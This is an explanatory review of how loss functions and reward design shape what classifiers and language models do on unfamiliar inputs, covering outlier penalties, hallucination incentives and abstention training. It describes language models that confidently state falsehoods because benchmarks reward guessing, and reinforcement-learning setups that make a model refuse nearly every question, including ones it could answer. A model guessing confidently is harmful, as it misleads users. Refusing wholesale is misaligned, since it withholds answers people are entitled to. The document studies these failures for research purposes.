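The evidence from the Amazon test set is weaker than the rest. To make the set more unfamiliar, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway. They also point out that their score can be misleading, because a test set of just one type of training image would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, yet the network might handle it well.

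### Why the constant terms take over

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights, adds constants called biases, and passes on the result. Suppose one unit has weights of 3 and 0 and a bias of 0.5. The signal (1, 0) produces 3.5, while the equally strong signal (0, 1) produces only the bias, 0.5. Kang and colleagues argue that training gives each layer weights that respond to a small number of patterns common in the training images. In their explanation, unfamiliar images match those patterns less well, so their signals shrink from layer to layer until the biases account for most of the output.

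They checked this on rotated handwritten digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. As they distorted the images more, the signals in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each signal lay in the directions the weights respond to. They also calculated what the last part of the network would output if it received a zero signal. The result was close to the optimal constant solution for both a cross-entropy network and one trained with squared error. Signals shrank similarly in a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches.

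Kang and colleagues also prove part of this mechanism under restrictive assumptions. The task has two classes, the inputs have length at most 1, and the network consists of ReLU layers with no biases. Training uses an exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and it fits every training example. The network must also be deeper and wider than one that could already classify those examples correctly. Each layer then responds almost entirely to a single direction, and if the signals from unfamiliar inputs have little overlap with that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues expect this small overlap because training never adjusted the network to respond to unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

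If a network's only bias is in the last layer, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore approximates the optimal constant solution only if those examples contain the two classes in about the same proportions as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant, and the signals inside the network grew. The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions approached the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but moved away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.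 Both exceptions fit the mechanism, since a strange input that happens to match what the weights respond to will produce a large signal, so developers can't assume that every strange input will lead to the default.

### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU network's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100%. This seems to contradict all of the above.

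The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the data. Each class score there is a slope times α plus a constant, so the gaps between scores grow in proportion to α. If two classes have scores that differ by 0.1 × α, the leading class has a probability of 52% at α = 1, 73% at α = 10 and more than 99.99% at α = 100. The constants, which decide the output in Kang and colleagues' account, become negligible. The theorem requires only a mild condition, that no two classes have identical slopes that far from the data.

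Both results can be true of the same network because Kang and colleagues' theorem limits the size of the input, whereas Hein and colleagues let it grow without limit. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 200 multiplies every class score by 200. At normal brightness, a strange pattern might produce a gap of only 0.05 between the top two class scores, which gives those classes nearly equal probabilities. At 200 times the brightness, the gap is 10, and the top class gets almost all the probability.

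Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images because pixels have a maximum brightness, but their experiments suggest that this limit does little to prevent high confidence on noise. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident about them, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they then brought the values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

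Less extreme images fall in between. The same network's confidence averaged 95% on its own test photographs, 80% on house numbers and 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. Confidence fell towards the default on the unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it was still far too high, because the optimal constant solution would have been 10%.

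The default answer depends on the network's architecture as well as the loss. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, which base their scores on the distance between the input and stored training examples. With the same cross-entropy loss, these networks give every class nearly equal probability on inputs far from the training data.

### Penalising confidence on sample outliers

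Developers can also train the default directly by adding unfamiliar images to the training set and penalising confidence on them. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich named this approach outlier exposure and took their sample outliers from large existing image collections. Hein and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, but used noise. Their training objective is

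cross-entropy on the training images + λ × average log of the highest class probability on the noise images.

The weight λ was set to 1. With ten classes, the added term is lowest when every class has a probability of 10%. Half the images in every training batch were noise, made by scrambling the pixels of training photographs or choosing pixels at random and then blurring the result. In a stricter version, they searched near each noise image for one on which the network was more confident, and applied the penalty to that image. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

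| Test images | No penalty | Noise penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise of the kind used in training | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 74% | 75% |

The penalty also lowered the network's confidence on images of house numbers, which it had never seen in training, without making it less accurate on CIFAR-10. But it had no effect on confidence for CIFAR-100 photographs or pictures of classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images. Similarly, in networks trained on handwritten digits, the stricter penalty lowered confidence on pictures of clothing from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters only from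 82% to 75%.

The stricter penalty worked better on classroom images when the network was trained on house numbers, reducing average confidence from 72% to 15%. Its effect therefore depends on the training images as well as on the sample outliers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that training on extra data does not, in practice, produce evenly spread probabilities on new kinds of outlier. That is true for the CIFAR-100 photographs but too pessimistic for the house numbers, where most of the excess confidence disappeared. Real photographs would probably make better sample outliers than noise for a network that will encounter other photographs, though developers would still have to choose them in advance.

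The penalty also can't remove the problem of extreme inputs. With the stricter version, the median factor by which noise had to be scaled up to make the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9.

### Four ways to train the same classifier

If the loss sets a network's default, then networks trained on the same images with different losses should differ in how well they recognise unfamiliar ones. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested four losses on ResNet-18, a common image network, with five training runs for each combination of loss and dataset. Besides cross-entropy, they used these three losses:

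- Average precision loss trains the network to give images of a class higher scores for that class than other images get.
- Prototype loss draws each image towards a central point for its class in the network's internal representation.
- Triplet loss trains the network to place an image closer to one of its own class than to one of another class.

Genç and colleagues gave every test image an unfamiliarity score and measured how well the scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. In each cell below, the first number is for unfamiliar images that resemble the training set, and the second is for those that resemble it less. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

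| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Average precision | 88.8 / 92.3 | 79.3 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 | 80.0 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent of the four losses. Triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it classified 68% of familiar images correctly, compared with 87% for cross-entropy.

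Genç and colleagues warn that they didn't isolate the effect of the loss, because they didn't calculate unfamiliarity the same way for every loss. For triplet loss, they used the distance to the nearest training image, and for the other losses they used the network's class probabilities. The fairest comparison is between cross-entropy and average precision, which shared the same final layer and the same unfamiliarity score, based on how evenly the probabilities were spread over the classes. On distant images, the choice between these two losses made a modest difference, and which was better depended on the dataset. Average precision was 1.4 points better for CIFAR-10, but 2.8 points worse for CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points worse for ImageNet-200.

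Kang and colleagues' hypothesis wouldn't have predicted these rankings, because neither average precision loss nor triplet loss has a unique optimal constant for the network to drift towards. Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so every constant output is equally good. Every constant output is also equally good under triplet loss, because it makes all distances zero.

### Better accuracy, less useful features

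A loss can also affect how a network handles unfamiliar inputs by influencing which features the network keeps. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times with each of nine objectives. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, while the best alternatives reached 77.9%. One of these was cosine softmax, which compares only the directions of the network's internal signals, not their lengths.

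They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on their internal features to recognise new kinds of things, and the ranking of the losses largely reversed. For identifying car models, features from cross-entropy gave 60.3% accuracy, those from cosine softmax 36.7%, and those from squared error 15.3%.

Their explanation is that the alternative losses pack the images of each class more tightly together. They measured this as

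1 − (average distance within classes ÷ average distance overall),

which gave 0.35 for cross-entropy, 0.64 for cosine softmax and 0.85 for squared error. A network that represents all dogs of one breed almost identically has discarded the differences among them. Those differences don't help with the original classes, but a new task might depend on them. Across the nine objectives, tighter classes went with worse performance on new tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

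A second experiment changed only the temperature, a setting of cosine softmax that affects how tightly the classes cluster. As it rose from 0.04 to 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (77.6% at both ends), but accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is strong evidence that the training objective affects what a network can do on new inputs even when accuracy on the ordinary test barely differs.

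The effect was much smaller when the classes stayed the same and only the style of the images changed. Kornblith and colleagues also tested the networks on sketches of ImageNet objects, where average accuracy ranged only from 21.8% to 24.8% across the objectives. Nearly all the alternatives did slightly better than cross-entropy on such altered images. So which loss generalises better can depend on whether the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the network was trained on.

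Training the whole network on the new task, instead of freezing it, removed most of the differences between the losses. Kornblith and colleagues found that average accuracy was then between 85.1% and 86.4%, whichever loss the network was first trained with. The losses had mainly affected the last third of the network, and those layers change most in further training.

The random seed also mattered. Networks trained with the same loss made more similar mistakes than networks trained with different losses, but even the most similar pair gave different answers on 13.9% of the ordinary test images.

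### Shape or brightness

In *The Effect of the Loss on Generalization* (2021), Baltatzis, Le Folgoc and colleagues looked more directly at which features a loss selects. They drew artificial lung nodules, the small growths that doctors look for on chest scans. Malignant nodules had spiky outlines and benign ones smooth outlines. In the training images, the malignant nodules were also brighter, so a network could use either shape or brightness to tell the two types apart.

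Baltatzis and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish benign from malignant nodules, using images in which the malignant ones were brighter. One network learned with cross-entropy and the other with a contrastive loss, which brings images of the same class together in the network's internal representation and pushes images of different classes apart. Both classified every training image correctly. When the researchers made the benign nodules brighter instead, the cross-entropy network still got 94% right, so it must have used shape. The contrastive network got 27% right, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it used brightness. Its accuracy was 100% when the malignant nodules were again the brighter ones.

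When Baltatzis and colleagues made the benign training nodules slightly darker, the cross-entropy network's accuracy on the reversed images dropped from 94% to 59%, so the results do not show that cross-entropy favours shape. The researchers had originally chosen brightness values that gave whole images the same average brightness in both classes, and the change made that average a usable clue again. The networks also differed in more than their loss, because the contrastive network learned its features first and a classifier trained with cross-entropy was then added on top. With only 200 images for training and validation, and no reported spread between runs, some of the difference could also be chance.

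### Does a more accurate classifier recognise strange images better?

Developers often change the loss as part of a larger training recipe, along with how long they train and how they alter the images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Up to about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the original recipe, more accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar images better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). The size of the decline varied with the detection method, and at least one method showed none.

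The tight classes that Kornblith and colleagues found may help with detecting unfamiliar images, even though they harm performance on new tasks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite a finding by Harun and colleagues that packing classes more tightly improves the detection of unfamiliar images but makes the network generalise to them less well. Van Amersfoort and colleagues worry that a network that discards too much may represent strange and familiar images identically, making the strange ones harder to detect. These views are compatible because tight clusters leave more empty space between classes, which helps detection only if a strange image lands there.

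### Can a loss teach a model to report its ignorance?

A model may give "cat" a probability of only 50% because it has learned that half of all such photographs show cats, or because it had too little relevant training data to estimate the probability. Some researchers therefore train networks to output a distribution over possible probabilities, which should be narrow when the data are sufficient and wide when they aren't. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that minimising a loss on observed outcomes doesn't reward a network for accurately reporting uncertainty that comes from too little data.

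A yes-or-no event illustrates the problem. Suppose one report puts the probability at exactly 0.5, and another treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the Brier score uses only the average probability, both reports lose 0.25 whatever happens, so training has no reason to prefer either. The alternative is to score every probability in the report and average the results, which gives

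(average p − y)² + variance of p.

The report of exactly 0.5 still has a loss of 0.25, but the wide report has a loss of 0.33. Reporting any ignorance now increases the loss, so the best report is always a single probability. Developers could add a term that rewards wide reports, but the weight of that term would then partly determine how much ignorance the network reports, regardless of the evidence.

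Collecting more than one label for each image can help a classifier learn the difference between a probability known to be 0.5 and one that is unknown. If the probability of "cat" is exactly 0.5, two independent labels for the same photograph will both be "cat" 25% of the time. If the probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, both labels will be "cat" 33% of the time. A loss on pairs of labels can therefore distinguish the two cases, but only for the kinds of images that have paired labels, which excludes unfamiliar ones.

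Another approach is to build a measure of uncertainty into the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measure how far an image's internal representation is from the centre of the nearest class, and treat a large distance as uncertainty. They also add a penalty that keeps the network sensitive to changes in its input. With this penalty, a single network matched or beat a group of separately trained networks at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. The method depends on unfamiliar images ending up far from every class.

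Kang and colleagues' reward network can abstain even if its outputs don't accurately reflect its uncertainty. It only has to predict a low enough reward for naming a class, and the penalty for a wrong answer can make that happen after a fairly small drift in its predictions. But the loss can't guarantee that the predictions will drift, as the faces with impulse noise showed.

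## Language models penalised for wrong answers

A language model can decline to answer by writing "I don't know", but many tests and training rewards give it no reason to. As a result, it often hallucinates, which means that it confidently states a plausible falsehood. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The model was told to respond only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates.

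### Why guessing pays

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that the way developers test models helps this habit persist. Most benchmarks count only the share of questions a model gets right, which encourages guessing just as the right-or-nothing training reward does. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of it wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

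Developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, training methods and which models to release, so over time the scores act somewhat like a training objective, although, unlike a loss function, they don't directly change a model's parameters.

### Facts that appear only once

In the first stage of training, cross-entropy rewards a model for matching its training text and has no special penalty for falsehoods. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly.

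Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They assume that the training text contains no errors and sometimes says "I don't know". Let s be the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's hallucination rate is then at least

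s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration and is usually small after this stage of training. For birthdays, E is 364. If 20% of 100 million examples are birthdays that appear once and δ is zero, the model must hallucinate at least 18% of the time.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, then about 20% of the time the model will have to produce a birthday it has never seen, and nearly every date it could pick will be wrong.

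A language model could say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but cross-entropy teaches it to do so only as often as the training text does. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that comes close to the minimum error rate. The model memorises every birthday in its training data. When asked about anyone else, it abstains as often as the text would and otherwise picks a date at random.

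The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that abstained on every fact it hadn't seen would have a large δ, and later training can make a model abstain more often. The theorem also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models invent references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the error penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. The rubric can deduct 3 points for a mistake, or it can give abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer and give a mistake nothing. Both set a 75% confidence threshold for answering. The same model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain more often when the penalty is high.

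To see whether this would change which systems look best, they tested four frontier models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model wrote two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. Each cell below shows the number without the check, then with it. The shares of wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
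|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 61% | 28% / 9% | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 42% | 44% / 14% | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 36% | 47% / 15% | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 34% | 30% / 20% | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check removed at least a third of each model's wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but only because Kalai and colleagues changed it in that case to have the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain.

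Stating the penalty had some effect even without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions.

### What a model falls back on

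In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) penalised wrong answers during training instead. Katie Kang also led the study in which image classifiers learned to abstain on noisy photographs, and these experiments test a similar idea on language models.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model could pick one of four answers or abstain. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version of the reward, abstaining also lost 3 points, and in the other it cost nothing. A random guess earns an average of

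0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75,

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On familiar questions, both versions produced models that favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the model that lost points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the model that could abstain for free increasingly did so. The same thing happened on TriviaQA, where models write short answers to trivia questions.

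"Unfamiliar" questions here are those that require knowledge the original model lacks. For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by having the original model attempt each question 12 times and counting the wrong answers. Because the test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions, the experiment shows that abstention carries over to new questions beyond the model's knowledge, but not that it carries over to a new kind of task.

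Their explanation resembles the optimal constant solution, except that the model's fallback response depends on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples rather than on the training data as a whole. Fine-tuning can easily connect a familiar question to its answer because the original model already contains the link. For unfamiliar questions there is no such link, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn whichever response does best on average across those questions.

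Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, provided a cleaner test. In one set of MMLU training examples, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50% each for B and C. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly, the predictions moved towards 25% for each letter.

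On TriviaQA, a model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. Kang and colleagues also trained a model on the same proportion of "I don't know" examples without matching them to the unfamiliar questions. That model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the second model's increase in abstention depended on which questions had the "I don't know" label.

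An error penalty does this matching automatically, because it falls mostly on questions the model can't answer. With supervised fine-tuning, developers must first find out which questions those are. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) did this for long answers by splitting them into claims or reasoning steps and checking each one. They then deleted the incorrect pieces or replaced them with "Unsure from Here", and fine-tuned on the result. At the most cautious setting, the share of correct pieces in a Llama 3 70B model's answers rose from 51% to 87%, but the answers were only 53% as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained on the same four domains for which they report results (biography, mathematics, coding and medicine).

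A penalty for false claims works only if the grader can recognise them. For long answers, developers often use a second language model, called a reward model, to predict the score, but it can also be wrong about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to give 2 points for each true claim in a biography and deduct 3 for each false one. The first was trained on biographies written by GPT-3.5 and scored unfamiliar claims far too high. The second was trained on Llama 2's own biographies, in which claims about unfamiliar people were mostly false, so it scored such claims low. After reinforcement learning, 53% of the claims in new biographies were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%.

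### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether developers need to train models to abstain. They told 11 frontier models that they could abstain and that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% of the questions wrong and the rest right averages about −9 points per question.

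Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response to stated penalties, perhaps because they used newer models or because a missing fact is easier to detect than a mistake in a long calculation. But at high penalties, the models in both experiments would have scored higher by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues call their alternative Reinforced Hesitation. It trains a separate model for each λ, using the three-valued reward (1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −λ for wrong). They first used it to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ at 20, the model abstained on everything.

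For a larger model trained on competition mathematics, a small penalty gave a much better trade-off than a large one. Raising the penalty, λ, from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% of problems, and right answers only from 88.5% to 87.6%, so the model avoided about six mistakes for each right answer it lost. With λ at 10, wrong answers fell to 2.8% but right answers fell to 62.9%, so the model lost about three right answers for each mistake it avoided, compared with no penalty.

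Qwen3-1.7B was trained on short medical questions from the MedMCQA collection, then tested outside that training data on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient in about 114 words. The two collections share no questions.

| λ | Confidence needed | MedMCQA: answered | MedMCQA: accuracy when answering | MedQA: answered | MedQA: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
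| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

On both collections, a larger penalty produced fewer but more accurate answers, and accuracy stayed above the confidence each penalty requires. The training caused this rather than the stated rule, since raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 before penalty training barely changed the abstention rate on MedMCQA, which went from 6.6% to 5.9%.

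The carry-over wasn't perfect. With λ at 1, the model answered many more of the long questions than the short ones, with slightly lower accuracy. It did tend to skip the harder questions. The model trained without a penalty was right 36% of the time on the 292 MedQA questions that the λ = 1 model usually skipped, compared with 52.5% overall. With λ at 5, the model answered so few questions that its average MedQA score was only 0.008 points above that of a model that never answers. The test also changed the format of the questions but not their subject, medicine.

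### Questions that have no answer

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to recognise questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as one that asks for x² + y without giving the value of y. Their reward doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. If a question has an answer, a correct response earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. If it has no answer, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing, and any other response earns 0.

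This reward discourages refusing a question just because it is hard. Suppose a model has no chance of solving a question, and the question has probability u of having no answer. Even if the model can always identify the missing information, refusing earns an average of 2u − 1 points, so it gains points on average only when u is above one half. When Liang and colleagues removed the deduction for needless refusals, the model refused 36.2% of the answerable questions in their test instead of 20.4%. It also correctly refused 82.4% of the unanswerable ones instead of 68.1%.

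On that test, which came from the same sources as part of the training data, correct refusals rose from 9.4% before training to 68.1% after. The gains were smaller on two benchmarks that weren't used in training. Correct refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware, where the model had less room to improve. This is evidence that abstention carries over to new sets of questions, but not necessarily to new subjects, because the training examples already ranged from mathematics and medicine to ethics and general knowledge.

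### How a penalty can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with the three-valued reward can push a model towards refusing every question, including those it would get right.

In one of their simulations, the model would get half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With λ at 4.5, the average scores for answering are

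0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 on an easy question, and

0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4 on a hard one.

The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.225 points over all questions. Answering everything averages −1.475, and answering nothing averages 0.

At the start of training, the model answers almost everything, and the hard questions produce the largest losses. Because the network uses many of the same parameters for every question, updates that make it less likely to answer hard questions can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. As it stops answering, its average reward rises from about −1.5 towards 0, which looks like steady improvement on the training curve.

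The model then has little chance to recover. Let P be its probability of answering a question, which depends on an internal score through an S-shaped curve. A small increase in that score changes the expected reward in proportion to

P × (1 − P) × the average score for answering.

The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when P is 0.5, but to only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no signal that answering an easy question would increase its reward.

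The KL penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to its original version does little to stop it from learning never to answer. The penalty's pull on the internal score also contains the factor P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering, so it fades along with the reward signal. The penalty for silence is also small. If the original model answered each question with a probability of 88%, never answering gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At a typical weight of 0.01, this subtracts about 0.02 points per question, while silence avoids an average loss of 1.3 points.

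Che and colleagues found the same collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, when they trained it on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed only the reward updates from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalty for errors on hard questions had suppressed right answers to other questions.

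A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, then began answering many of them again.

The collapse can happen only when wrong answers are penalised and answering every question would lose points on average. These conditions are probably common, at least for difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues cite a benchmark on which at least 33 of more than 36 public models scored below zero, even with λ at only 1.

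Some of the Reinforced Hesitation models also refused almost every question for part of their training. With λ at 10, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. The medical model with λ at 10 ended up abstaining on more than 99% of questions, but this may not be a collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that a model should be 91% confident before answering under this penalty, and none of their medical models was that accurate even on the questions it chose to answer.

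### How normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, can also change the penalty that developers intended. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and GRPO adjusts the reward for each one before using it in an update:

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The normalisation step divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is right, its reward is 1, the group average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its adjusted reward is 2.65. If the answer is wrong and λ is 4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its adjusted reward is −2.65. The adjusted reward is still −2.65 when λ is 9 or 100.

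Right and wrong answers therefore have equal weight, as they would if λ were 1. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, although a λ of 4.5 is supposed to require 82%. Che and colleagues show that this happens when the model answers so rarely that a group seldom contains more than one answer. When answers are more common, the intended threshold applies again. For questions the model would get right between 50% and 82% of the time, training therefore encourages answering when answers are rare and discourages it when they are common, and the model can settle at answering roughly once per group. How often it abstains on these questions then depends on group size, not on λ.

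This may help explain why TruthRL, a method Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal, as Che and colleagues note. TruthRL uses GRPO with λ already fixed at 1, so the normalisation couldn't distort its penalty. Che and colleagues add that its training questions may not have made answering everything a losing policy.

### One model for many penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient if some users want a best guess and others want an answer only when it is almost certainly right. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model with the penalty λ stated in each prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separate models. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues had the same aim, but the model's behaviour barely changed with the stated target.

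In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier method's failure to normalisation, which removes the penalty from any group of responses with only two different rewards. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the normalised rewards are 1 and −1 at every λ. Most groups in the team's training runs had only one or two different rewards.

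Their prompt states a target accuracy p for the questions the model answers, and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points. They removed the division by the standard deviation, but then high targets could dominate training, because a target of 0.9 has a penalty of 9. So they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − p)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. At a target of 0.9, this lowered the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 over the course of training, and the penalty for a wrong one from 9 to 0.9, without changing the confidence needed to answer.

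The models were trained on mathematics and HotpotQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. TruthRL's results barely changed with the target in the same comparison, which isn't surprising because it uses one fixed penalty. These figures are averages over all eight benchmarks, so they don't show whether TruthRL's abstention carried over to any particular new subject.

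The next table shows the larger model's results on six of the benchmarks. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. It counts as zero for any target the model met. The score is 1 − p points for a right answer, −p for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary right-or-nothing training and the second is for training with targets.

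| Benchmark | Subject | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 0.221 / 0.000 | −0.169 / 0.091 |
| HotpotQA | general knowledge | 0.038 / 0.009 | 0.222 / 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 0.020 / 0.002 | 0.300 / 0.336 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.108 / 0.072 | 0.026 / 0.112 |
| AA-Omniscience | hard factual questions | 0.265 / 0.209 | −0.198 / −0.015 |
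| SimpleQA-Verified | hard factual questions | 0.372 / 0.368 | −0.309 / −0.132 |

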